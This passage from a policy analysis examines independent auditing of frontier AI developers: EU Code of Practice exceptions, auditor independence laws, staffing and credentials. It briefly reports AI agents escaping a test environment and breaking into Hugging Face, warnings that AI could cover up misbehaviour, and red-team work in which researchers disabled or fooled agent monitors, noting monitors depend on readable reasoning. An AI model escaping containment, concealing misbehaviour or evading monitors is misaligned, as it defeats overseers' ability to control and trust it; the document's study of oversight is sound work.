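The two 20-day periods come from examples in the Code. The other intervals are assumptions, and ten business days is not long to negotiate access to an unreleased model.

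Suppose three organisations apply to evaluate a model. A university group has published good work on testing models for hacking skill, but it keeps its data on shared departmental computers. A security consultancy has excellent security protocols but has never tested a model. A nonprofit evaluator meets every condition but has nobody free until 3 May.

A developer that wanted an outside test could ask the university group and the consultancy to work as one team, with the consultancy hosting the data. If they can't agree on terms by 19 February, the developer can use the exception, but it has to account for the missing test.

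The developer's framework treats the risk as acceptable if the model's score on a hacking test, plus a safety margin, is below 50 percent. The developer's staff measured a score of 43 percent. With the usual margin of 5 points, the total is 48 and the model passes. If the developer raises the margin to 8 points because no outsider checked the result, the total is 51, and it must strengthen its safeguards, restrict the release or hold the model back, and then assess the risk again. If it raises the margin to only 6 points, the total is 49 and it can release the model on schedule. The Code doesn't specify how much to raise the margin, so the developer's choice determines whether the model passes.

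The AI Office might still object that the nonprofit would have been available if the developer had asked sooner. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) paraphrases the exception as applying when developers cannot secure evaluators after "reasonable efforts", but the word used in the Code is "early". A developer that had known its release date since October would have difficulty defending a search that began in January.

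The Office might not see the developer's justification for its failed search for outside evaluators until after the release. If the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report on 6 April and wait up to 15 business days, until 27 April, for the full one. The developer must describe in the interim report whether outside evaluators influenced the decision, but it can leave the justification for the full report.

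### Does the Code require a governance audit?

Testing a model doesn't show whether the board saw the result or whether staff followed the release procedure. The Code does not require every developer to hire an auditor to check.

The Code (Samwald et al.) requires developers to make someone responsible for assuring the board, or a similar independent body, that the company's risk processes are adequate. This assurance must be internal and, "as appropriate", external. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing the risk, so the AI Office could argue that a developer with a weak internal audit team needs an outside auditor. The European Commission's legal analysis, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), identifies this measure as the part of the commitment that most needs clarification.

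The Code's closest equivalent to the Illinois audit is a review of the developer's framework at least every 12 months once a model is on the market. The review covers whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework is adequate, which Illinois does not require its auditors to judge. The developer can do this review itself. For security, however, a developer without enough expertise of its own must obtain regular independent reviews.

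### What changed between the drafts

Three drafts preceded the final text, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to Freshfields' *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reported that the first draft would have required signatories to "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and named the AI Office as one possible tester.

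Industry commenters on the drafts objected to having to give evaluators ample time, computing power and unrestricted access. One proposal was for the Code merely to encourage outside assessment, and only if the model posed additional risks, the developer lacked expertise and qualified assessors were available. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally* reported that some industry bodies still called the external risk assessments in the third draft "burdensome".

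The final text keeps the duty, so even a developer with excellent in-house experts still needs an outside evaluator. But its two exceptions resemble the other conditions in that proposal, and it no longer names the AI Office as a tester. It also requires outsiders only for model evaluations, not for the broader risk assessment, which the Code's glossary defines to include deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The final text leaves that decision to the developer. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, said that developers had "obtained important concessions", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*.

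The Code's recitals defend the exception for similar models as proportionate, on the grounds that scrutiny should match the risk and developers need not repeat assessments that are still valid. This is sensible for a slightly altered model whose predecessor had a thorough outside test.

This reasoning is less convincing when the predecessor had no outside cyber test. The model released on 6 April after the failed search has completed the full assessment, so it can serve as a reference model. If the developer releases a cheaper version in September with the same scores, that version can also go without an outside cyber test. Any mistake the developer's staff made about the first model would carry over to the second.

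The recitals don't explain the exception for failed searches. It probably exists because qualified evaluators are scarce, and without it a few busy organisations could hold up any release in Europe. The drafters could have required a short delay or let the AI Office supply an evaluator. Instead, the final text allows smaller companies to ask the Office for help and leaves larger ones to judge the consequences themselves.

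The Code provides a partial remedy after release. Developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. A failed search for evaluators does not excuse them. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. However, this part of the Code doesn't repeat the words "adequately qualified", and developers write the selection criteria.

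*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues more broadly that developers still partly define compliance and safety by their own criteria, and are not required to disclose choices, such as when to stop testing, as decisions. This criticism applies to both exceptions, because the developer chooses the benchmarks used to show that a model is similar and decides how much uncertainty a missing test adds.

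### How developers have applied it

There is little public evidence, partly because the Code requires developers to publish only summaries of the Model Reports they give the AI Office, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce risk. In a summary, developers must describe the results and safeguards in general terms, but they don't have to disclose that they searched for an evaluator and found none.

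OpenAI has signed the Code, which gives 20 days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, but SecureBio had only four days with Astra. This doesn't prove a breach, since the 20 days are an example and other evaluators may have had longer.

The AI Office's first formal requests for information asked developers about independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. That article dates the requests to 29 August 2026, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Punto Informatico named Anthropic and OpenAI as recipients. If the Office publishes their answers, they should show how often developers have relied on the exceptions.

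### Experts whom the Commission appoints

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can test a model without the developer's consent if the developer's answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing (European Commission, *Article 92*) and can fine a developer that refuses access.

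*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, lets the European Commission choose these experts by publishing a call with selection criteria and building a standing list from the responses, by appointing members of the scientific panel directly, or by using an EU procurement procedure. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) reports that the panel has 60 members, announced on 1 June 2026. Candidates needed a PhD or equivalent experience and had to be independent of any AI provider, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts AI scientific panel*.

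These experts can receive much better access than a developer might offer an evaluator it chose itself. The Commission may demand every level of access that the developer's employees have, and may require the developer to switch off logging of the experts' activity. A developer can object to an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on that ground only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

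Qualifying as an outside evaluator under the Code doesn't qualify someone as a Commission-appointed expert, or the reverse. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), which invited experts to the workshop on scoring evaluators, expressly excluded the requirements for Commission-appointed experts. Under the Code, evaluators should have security protocols in place, while the Commission considers whether an expert has them or "has access to" them. The university group with the shared computers might therefore be able to test the same model for the Commission, using someone else's secure systems.

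## Checking that the auditor is independent

An auditor that knows enough to find a developer's mistakes may still have reasons not to report them. It may own shares in the developer, want the contract again next year, or have helped design the controls it is checking. Illinois and California have written rules against some of these conflicts, and accountants and certification bodies have older ones.

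California's registry law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), binds every registered auditor who checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The state's law on independent verification organizations (IVOs), reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), instead mostly lists what the state must consider before it designates one. Accountants follow the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' code of conduct or a similar international code. The general standard for bodies that certify management systems is ISO/IEC 17021-1.

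| Check | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | Accountants' codes | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial interest | Bans any, in either direction | Bans financial, business, job or other ties likely to impair independence | State considers how the IVO manages conflicts | Ban direct and material indirect interests | Certifier must manage threats to impartiality |
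| Fees tied to results | Bans them | No express ban | Bans them | Generally ban them | Commercial pressure must not compromise impartiality |
| Dependence on one client | No rule | No express limit | State considers operational and management dependence | Treat heavy dependence as a threat | Certifier must review its sources of income |
| Reviewing own work | No rule | Bans it | No express rule | Restrict it | Bans consultancy on management systems |
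| Staff moves | Report must list conflicts | No job talks during the audit; 12-month gap for some former staff of the developer | No express rule | Restrict them | Usually a two-year gap after consulting for the client |
| Publication | Developer publishes a redacted report | Auditor reports to the developer | IVO reports yearly on methods and funding | Auditor reports to the client | Certifier confirms whether a certificate is valid |

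AB 1405 also treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow California accountancy law and their institute's code and attestation standards. An accounting firm and a nonprofit evaluator could therefore do the same audit under different rules.

### Ownership, fees and dependence

An act of the Illinois General Assembly bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The act sets no minimum size for that interest, so a firm that held a handful of Alphabet shares might be unable to audit Google. But the ban mentions only the developer and the auditor, so if the auditor is a firm, it doesn't clearly cover a lead auditor who personally owns shares. The audit report must still disclose the conflicts of everyone on the team.

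Business ties are harder to classify. Accenture, whose staff are to work inside Anthropic as evaluators, also promotes Anthropic's products to other companies. If "financial interest" means only shares or loans, that arrangement would not stop Accenture from auditing Anthropic in Illinois. AB 1405 expressly covers business relationships, so in California Accenture would have to show that this one could not reasonably be expected to impair its judgment.

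Illinois and SB 813 both let the developer pay the auditor but forbid it to make the fee depend on the result. SB 813 also allows payment at "reasonable market rates", presumably to stop developers from rewarding a friendly IVO with an inflated fee. The market-rate standard will be hard to apply at first because some of the best-known evaluators charge nothing.

A developer can reward a favourable report by hiring the same auditor again, even if it pays no bonus. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in autumn 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that the developers keep working with them, CalMatters reported. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California Assembly member behind the registry law, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said much the same to her, and she wondered what they were leaving out of their reports.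 METR's case shows that this pressure doesn't depend on fees, since even an unpaid evaluator needs access to the models.

The laws are weakest on auditors' financial dependence on their clients. Illinois has no rule about it, and SB 813 sets no numerical limit, though each IVO must report relevant changes in its funding every year. For financial audits of listed companies and similar clients, the international accountants' code requires extra safeguards once a client provides more than 15 percent of a firm's fees for two years running. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay below that line, and only six companies signed the White House accord. A large accounting firm would easily stay below it because of its other clients, even if it knew far less about AI.

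### Reviewing one's own work and changing employers

AB 1405 bars an auditor from evaluating anything it "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the developer. This could exclude some of the most knowledgeable candidates. For example, a biosecurity group that designed a developer's test for whether a model is too dangerous to release can't audit whether that test is sound.

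The rule is less clear about advice. Illinois requires an auditor who finds a material deviation to include any recommendations for improving compliance, and AB 1405 has a similar requirement for deficiencies. If the developer adopts the advice, next year's audit will cover the result. Naming a fault and suggesting a general remedy probably doesn't amount to material design, but writing the new procedure would. A careful auditor would suggest the remedy and let the developer's staff write the procedure.

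AB 1405 sets two limits on audit staff. Nobody may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the developer while taking part in its audit. An auditor also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the developer and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit or played a material part in it. For example, an engineer who ran a developer's cyber tests until March 2029 could not audit those tests until March 2030, but a former salesperson could start at once.

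The law doesn't stop an auditor from joining the developer the day after the audit ends. An earlier draft, which Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* reproduces, banned such moves for 12 months and expressly overrode California's general rule against restraints on changing jobs. Without that ban, an auditor who hopes for a job at the developer can wait until the audit ends to discuss it.

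### Who controls the report

Illinois lets the developer redact the audit report before publishing it. AB 1405 only requires the auditor to give its report to the developer. That report must describe any gaps in evidence or access, so if the developer withheld records, the report would include that, though the public might never see it. Under SB 813, the IVO redacts its own yearly report, but that report covers the IVO's methods, funding and governance, and doesn't have to include its findings about any particular developer.

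More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 asking developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio. None of the three laws requires both.

METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude shows why editorial control matters. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asked people not to describe that work as audits. It had worked under confidentiality agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and lacked enough access for a proper evaluation.

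### METR's unpaid report and Anthropic's paid evaluators

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to report on the incident. METR said it took no payment for the work, according to CNBC (2026). It had recently raised about $71 million in commitments, so a fee from OpenAI would hardly have mattered.

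METR did depend on OpenAI in other ways. OpenAI chose to invite METR in and held the records it needed. The California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that OpenAI also gave METR about $400,000 in free credits for its models. That is less than 0.6 percent of the $71 million. The more serious concern is that the investigation used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up misbehaviour. An official judging this report should ask how much of the model's work people checked.

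Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Accenture's staff may see more than an evaluator who visits for a week, but Anthropic pays for the work directly. Anthropic justified this by the urgency of the work and says that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It also acknowledged that nobody has settled what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Payment alone would not disqualify Accenture under any of the three laws, but if its staff help repair the safeguards they test, AB 1405 would bar Accenture from auditing those repairs.

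### The OpenAI dismissals

An independent auditor still needs the developer's employees to speak freely. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with the outside investigators. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that the company told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he leaked intellectual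 property, which he denies. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports his fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. Its statement, quoted in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* by the blogger thezvi, said its investigation had confirmed that they mishandled such information outside established procedures. It said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group, and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. OpenAI also said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, which included continued work with outside evaluators, and that it was finalising contracts with those evaluators.

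The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not published the details of the alleged misconduct, and the researchers say they never received them, which makes the accusation hard to disprove. On 22 October METR posted the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found new weaknesses. The work may predate the dismissals, so it is weak evidence about whether the relationship survived them.

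Whichever account is true, other employees may now hesitate to talk to evaluators. The independence rules don't address this. Illinois gives auditors access to necessary "materials" but its audit clause doesn't mention interviews, and the whistleblower clause in AB 1405 protects people who report misconduct by an auditor. Developers and auditors could reduce the uncertainty by agreeing in writing, before work starts, on who may share what and through which channel. Employees would then know the limits, and an outsider could check a later accusation against the written agreement.

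### Would competing auditors be careful ones?

*Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from Andrew Freedman's organisation Fathom, proposes a market for verification in which the government sets the safety outcomes that AI systems must achieve and licensed organisations compete to check whether they do. Developers would join voluntarily, in return for a trusted mark and more legal certainty. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that developers can't grade their own work, since the public learned of the summer 2026 hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them.

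The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, accepts the need for outside checks but expects a developer that must pay a licensed verifier to prefer one that applies the government's minimum rules quickly and cheaply. Stricter verifiers would then lose business. Scholl's example is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate packages of loans, and took their business elsewhere if an agency refused the top rating. The government had certified the agencies too, but the penalties came years later and never threatened their survival, whereas refusing a bank cost them money immediately.

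Customers may not correct this. Someone buying a building wants strict fire rules because they might be inside if it burns down. Scholl argues that a company buying an AI model may instead see light oversight as a benefit, since much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

Freedman shares the worry about paid verifiers but thinks government oversight can deal with it. He told CNBC that, without oversight, verifiers could come to depend on the big developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their favour. Under his plan, a verifier that failed to ensure the required outcomes could lose its licence.

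The disagreement is about whether the government would notice careless verification in time. Catastrophes are rare, so a poor verifier could approve dangerous practices for years without a visible failure. The comparison with rating agencies is persuasive on this point, but Scholl goes too far in concluding that such a market will always put speed and cost first. A regulator could repeat a sample of each verifier's tests every year and suspend verifiers whose results it couldn't reproduce. This would penalize careless verifiers sooner, if the regulator could hire people able to repeat the tests.

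### What the remedies cost

**State assignment** prevents developers from shopping for an auditor. According to CalMatters, a panel convened by Governor Newsom recommended in late 2026 that California consider it, along with licences that the state could revoke. One of the panel's four members, Gillian Hadfield, helped to develop the idea of a verification market, so at least one supporter of that idea is open to restricting the developer's choice.

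Scholl notes that random assignment would also remove the reward for building better tests, since a better verifier would get no more work than a mediocre one. The state could give more assignments to verifiers whose findings are confirmed by a second check, but it would need experts to judge that.

A more immediate difficulty is that experts are scarce, and strict rules on self-review and staff moves make assignment less useful by shrinking the group from which the state can choose. Suppose the state has 30 auditors on its list and six can assess biological risks. Two of the six designed tests for the developer in question, one relies on a biologist who left the developer five months ago, and one is fully booked. That leaves the state two to choose from.

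**Pooled fees** sacrifice less expertise. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pay into a common fund for evaluators. Steady money from a fund might also help small groups hire. But somebody has to decide who receives the money, and if the developers control the fund, evaluators still have to please them as a group. A fund also doesn't give evaluators access to models, so the soft pressure that Saurous described would remain unless the law guaranteed access too.

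**Rotation** means replacing the auditor after a fixed number of years. None of the three state laws requires it. A new auditor has less reason to defend old conclusions, but needs months to learn how the developer's systems work. In a field this small, the developer might also alternate between two firms. American rules for audits of listed companies require the lead partner to change every five years but let the firm stay. Illinois could easily adopt the same rule, since a named lead auditor already has to sign each report.

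**Cooling-off periods** waste the most expertise where the knowledge is newest. If a developer's former employee must wait a year before auditing it, some of what that person knows is obsolete by then. A ban on joining the developer after an audit might lead researchers who want to keep that option open to refuse audit work altogether. California could limit the ban to the lead auditor and others who shape the conclusion, which would leave junior testers free to join the developer.

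## Assembling a team with both kinds of expertise

Independence rules exclude some candidates from an already small group. Robin Bloomfield, who co-founded the British safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on both nuclear safety and AI evaluation, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the developers during their careers. METR, for instance, has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI companies' staff, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff. Few people are both expert in every relevant field and free of ties to developers, so in practice an audit needs a team whose members cover one another's gaps.

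### What the team has to know

An audit under a law like Illinois's calls for roughly six kinds of skill:

| Skill | Example of the work | Who usually has it | What they usually lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, sampling and evidence | Choosing which releases to check and confirming that the records are genuine | Financial, IT and certification auditors | Knowledge of how models and tests of models fail |
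| Internal controls | Finding out who can overrule a failed safety test | Internal auditors, risk managers | The same |
| Model evaluation | Judging whether a test drew out everything the model can do | Machine-learning researchers | Experience of auditing a company |
| Threat knowledge | Judging whether a test resembles a real step in making a weapon | Virologists, chemists, nuclear specialists, hackers | Experience of testing models |
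| Security | Checking who could copy an unreleased model | Penetration testers, security assessors | Knowledge of biological and chemical threats |
| Legal interpretation | Deciding whether "release" includes use by the developer's own staff | Lawyers | Technical knowledge |

Sampling is easy to underrate. Suppose a developer put new models into internal use 200 times in a year and skipped the required test ten times. An auditor who checks 25 of the 200 at random will miss all ten failures about a quarter of the time. With a sample of 60, that chance falls to about 3 percent. An evaluator who picks the most interesting models may learn more about those models, but can't calculate the chance of missing failures among the rest.

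Some of these skills often come together. Many IT auditors, for example, understand both internal controls and security. Virologists who know how to test a model, or model testers who have audited a company, are much rarer. METR's recent hiring follows this pattern. Its *Progress Report* (2026) mentions researchers from leading PhD programmes, infrastructure contractors who became employees, and operations and policy staff, but no auditors. That makes sense for a research group, but METR would need to hire or borrow auditors to take on the whole Illinois audit.

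Large firms can draw on AI specialists of their own. The evaluators Accenture is sending to Anthropic come from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, according to CNBC. In-house specialists are easier to schedule, but having them doesn't give the rest of the firm their expertise.

### How many people can do the technical work

METR now has more money than it can easily use to hire staff. CNBC reported that it received $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) had announced about $17 million from a philanthropic initiative. Yet in summer 2026 METR had only around 35 employees, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, even though it was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. In November its website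 named 27 technical staff, METR's term for its researchers and engineers.

METR's president, Chris Painter, thinks the field could grow very quickly once an industry norm or a regulation is in place. His remarks appear in 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by Business Insider. He suggested that clear rules might persuade more of the developers' employees to join METR, which pays similar salaries but can't offer shares. Even if he's right, California's 12-month rule would at first keep some of these recruits from auditing their former employers.

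Other specialist groups are growing too, though much of that growth is in neighbouring work:

- Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their users or developers, became a public benefit corporation in January 2026. Apollo Research (2026) cited rising demand for its evaluations, and announced a separate team to build products for monitoring AI agents. If a developer bought one of those products, California's ban on auditing one's own work would probably stop Apollo from auditing that part of the developer's controls.
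- The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) promotes independent audits. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded it. At its launch it had raised $7.5 million towards the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.
- Vals AI, a commercial evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, CNBC reported. It mostly tests how well models do jobs in fields such as law and finance. Inc. Russia adds that it also tests for cyber and biological risks, that developers pay for its tests, and that it planned another 10 to 15 hires when it had 25 staff.

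Headcounts at commercial evaluators therefore overstate the supply of people who can judge catastrophic risk. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, makes the related complaint that many evaluations look only at performance and leave out things like how often a model writes insecure software.

Governments employ some of the same experts. The American testing centre, CAISI, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). As of November 2026, it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. An Illinois official who wanted a second opinion on an auditor's technical work could not expect much help from it.

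The largest group works for the developers. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reported in March 2026 that the research firm Glass.ai had identified 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Glass.ai searched public profiles and counted generously, including fellows on temporary contracts. Three of the companies still called the estimate too low but wouldn't give their own figures. Even twice that number would be a small pool for staffing developers, evaluators, governments and a new audit profession.

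### What the certificates test

An audit firm can't solve the problem by asking applicants for a certificate. The credentials that a team might list cover the following ground:

| Credential | What it tests | Does it cover frontier risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Certified public accountant | Accounting, auditing, tax and business law | No |
| Certified Information Systems Auditor, from ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors | Auditing and protecting IT systems; also requires work experience | No |
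| Advanced in AI Audit, from ISACA | AI governance and risk, AI operations, audit tools and techniques | Not as a subject of its own |
| AI Governance Professional, from the privacy body IAPP | Laws and good practice for developing and using AI | Not in depth |
| ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor, from various training companies | Leading an audit of an AI management system | No |
| OffSec Certified Professional, a hacking qualification | Breaking into computers in a day-long practical exam | Tests cyber skill, but not the testing of models |

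ISACA launched its AI audit certificate in 2025 for people who already hold a recognised audit qualification. It should help experienced IT auditors understand the machine-learning researchers they work with on a joint team. But it adds AI knowledge to existing auditors, so even a large number of holders would barely increase the supply of people who can test a model for dangerous abilities.

For those people, the audit firm has to look at their previous work, including the tests they designed and any mistakes other researchers found in those tests. A professional body could eventually do better by copying the hacking exam. It could give candidates a model with a hidden ability and a flawed report saying the ability is absent, then ask them to find the ability and the flaw.

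### Bringing a specialist into an assurance engagement

Accountants have long signed opinions that depend on other people's expertise, as when an oil company's auditor relies on geologists. ISAE 3000, the main international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial statements, allows this under certain conditions, and the American attestation standards are similar.

Suppose an accounting firm wants to give an opinion on whether a developer kept its promise to test for biological risk. It hires a biologist who has designed such tests. The firm must first check that she is competent and objective, and ask about any interests or relationships that could bias her. It must understand her field well enough to agree with her on what she will examine and to judge whether her work is good enough to support the opinion. The firm can mention her in its report, but it must not imply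 that her involvement reduces its responsibility for the conclusion.

The partner who leads the engagement needs extensive training and experience in assurance, and enough understanding of the subject to accept responsibility for the conclusion. She doesn't need to know how to grow a virus, for example, but she should be able to ask why a test result might be wrong and recognise a poor answer.

In the conflicting filter results from the first section, the developer recorded 99.2 percent of requests stopped and the evaluator recorded 388 out of 400. The difference is probably not due to chance. If the filters stopped 99 percent of requests like the evaluator's, about four of the 400 would get through on average, and the chance of 12 or more getting through would be roughly one in a thousand, assuming the requests were independent. So the evaluator's requests were probably harder to stop than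 the developer's, and the partner should ask the specialist which set better represents what a determined attacker would try. She needs to understand this reasoning to judge the specialist's answer.

An audit firm can use as evidence a report from an evaluator that the developer hired before release. But the developer and evaluator agreed the scope and access for that work, so the firm has to check whether those terms left out anything it needs for its audit opinion. If they did, the firm may have to pay its own specialist to cover it.

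### How joint teams go wrong

The simplest failure is that a question goes unanswered because everyone thinks somebody else is answering it. For example, a biologist might confirm that a test was well designed, and an accountant might confirm that the result in the developer's file is genuine. Neither checks that the tested model was the version the developer released, because the biologist regards that as record-keeping and the accountant regards it as technical. A written list that assigns each question to a named person would prevent most such gaps.

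An audit report can also distort technical findings. METR's *Progress Report* describes how one of its researchers worked inside Anthropic to test the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR concluded that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes. Because current models need to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, METR judged that they would find it very hard to do the same. An auditor would need to report both the test result and this conclusion, because the result alone would suggest that the control had failed, and the conclusion alone would omit that the control depends on models continuing to reason in readable text. The specialist should read the final wording and be able to record a disagreement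 that the partner can't delete.

Auditors and evaluators also treat secrecy differently. Auditors often hide which records they will check, so that nobody can tidy them up beforehand. Evaluators may find less if they keep too much distance from the developer. Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) describes an early test of Anthropic's models by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), from which METR later split off. ARC shared few details of its approach in order to stay impartial. Anthropic concluded that disclosing more information in advance would have helped ARC find worrying behaviour. A joint team can keep its sample of records secret while discussing its technical tests openly.

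Every extra organisation on the team also gives attackers another way in. METR (2026) reported two security incidents that year in its *Updates*. In March, attackers stole a digital key that gave access to public models, and later somebody systematically probed METR's systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. A lead auditor who brings in a small laboratory should either check its security or have its staff work on the developer's or the audit firm's machines.

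### A staffing estimate for Illinois in 2028

The number of safety experts needed for the first year of Illinois audits depends on the number of developers, the hours per audit and the share of those hours that requires a safety expert. A safety expert here is someone who can test models or judge the relevant threats. Nobody has done one of these audits, so all three figures are assumptions.

Six companies signed the White House accord. Amazon and Microsoft might also meet the law's thresholds, so suppose that eight developers need an audit. Suppose each audit takes 4,000 hours and safety experts do 40 percent of it, or 1,600 hours. That would allow ten weeks of one person's time for each of four topics: biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks, loss of control, and the quality of the developer's evaluations. If a full-time expert can spend 1,600 hours a year on audits, the calculation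 is:

8 developers × 4,000 hours × 40% ÷ 1,600 hours = 8 full-time experts

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Assumption | Low | Central | High | Experts needed, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 5 | 8 | 12 | 5 to 12 |
| Hours per audit | 1,500 | 4,000 | 12,000 | 3 to 24 |
| Share needing safety experts | 20% | 40% | 60% | 4 to 12 |

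The hours per audit matter most, because they depend on how the auditor defines the job. An auditor who reads the files and interviews staff might finish in 1,500 hours. Repeating the developer's most important tests could take several times as long.

Recent projects suggest that the central figure may be too low for a demanding audit. METR and Redwood's three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring took two people about 240 hours in total and covered a single control. The blog listing beside Apollo Research's *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024) describes a larger pilot at OpenAI, published in November 2026, with six evaluators over four months. If they worked full time, they spent about 3,800 hours, more than twice the 1,600 assumed here. Eight audits of that size would need 19 full-time experts.

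Eight experts would be about 30 percent of the technical staff listed on METR's website, and 19 would be about 70 percent. Those staff already have other work. METR's *Updates* lists eight reviews or tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, risk reports or monitoring between March and early November 2026. METR also may not want to do the audits. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said its priority was the science of evaluation and that it didn't need to be an auditor to succeed, since others could use its methods.

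Any shortage of experts would be worse if all eight developers wanted their audits done in the same three months. Each expert could then contribute only about 400 hours, and the central estimate of experts needed would rise from eight to 32. Illinois could avoid this by giving developers different audit dates.

At an assumed rate of $400 an hour, a 4,000-hour audit costs $1.6 million, which companies of this size can easily afford. But if auditors compete on speed and cost, as Scholl expects, they will spend fewer hours on each audit, and the apparent shortage of experts will shrink because audits have become less thorough.

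### Attempts to build a profession

AI auditors began to organise before the frontier audit laws existed. In December 2023, academics and practitioners launched the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. They planned a code of conduct, training courses and eventually a certification programme, according to Semafor. One founder, Shea Brown of the audit firm BABL AI, said everybody was talking about standards but the people doing the work also needed to be professionals.

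The association grew out of work on everyday uses of algorithms, such as hiring, insurance and healthcare. A New York City law requiring bias audits of hiring software had already created some demand for this work. Its members' experience examining how people actually use a system would help on a frontier audit, but testing hiring software for bias doesn't prepare anyone to judge a test of whether a model could help build bioweapons. Several founders told Semafor that different systems need different audit methods, which suggests that a general certificate for AI auditors would be weak evidence of fitness for frontier work.

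AVERI concentrates on frontier developers. At its launch, Brundage and more than 30 researchers and governance specialists published a framework that grades audits by how much assurance they provide. Evaluators have their own industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum, whose chair, Conrad Stosz, told NPR that transparency about evaluations is "quite poor overall right now". These groups can define good work and publicise bad practice, but they can't yet stop an incompetent person from offering audits, because no law requires auditors to have their approval.

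The British government is helping to develop the profession. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, covers a much wider market than frontier developers. An earlier government study counted 524 firms offering AI assurance in the UK, of which only 84 specialised in it. The roadmap proposed a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills that assurance work requires, and set out what information assurers need from clients. Certification or registration of individuals could follow. The government also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods and planned to open it in spring 2026.

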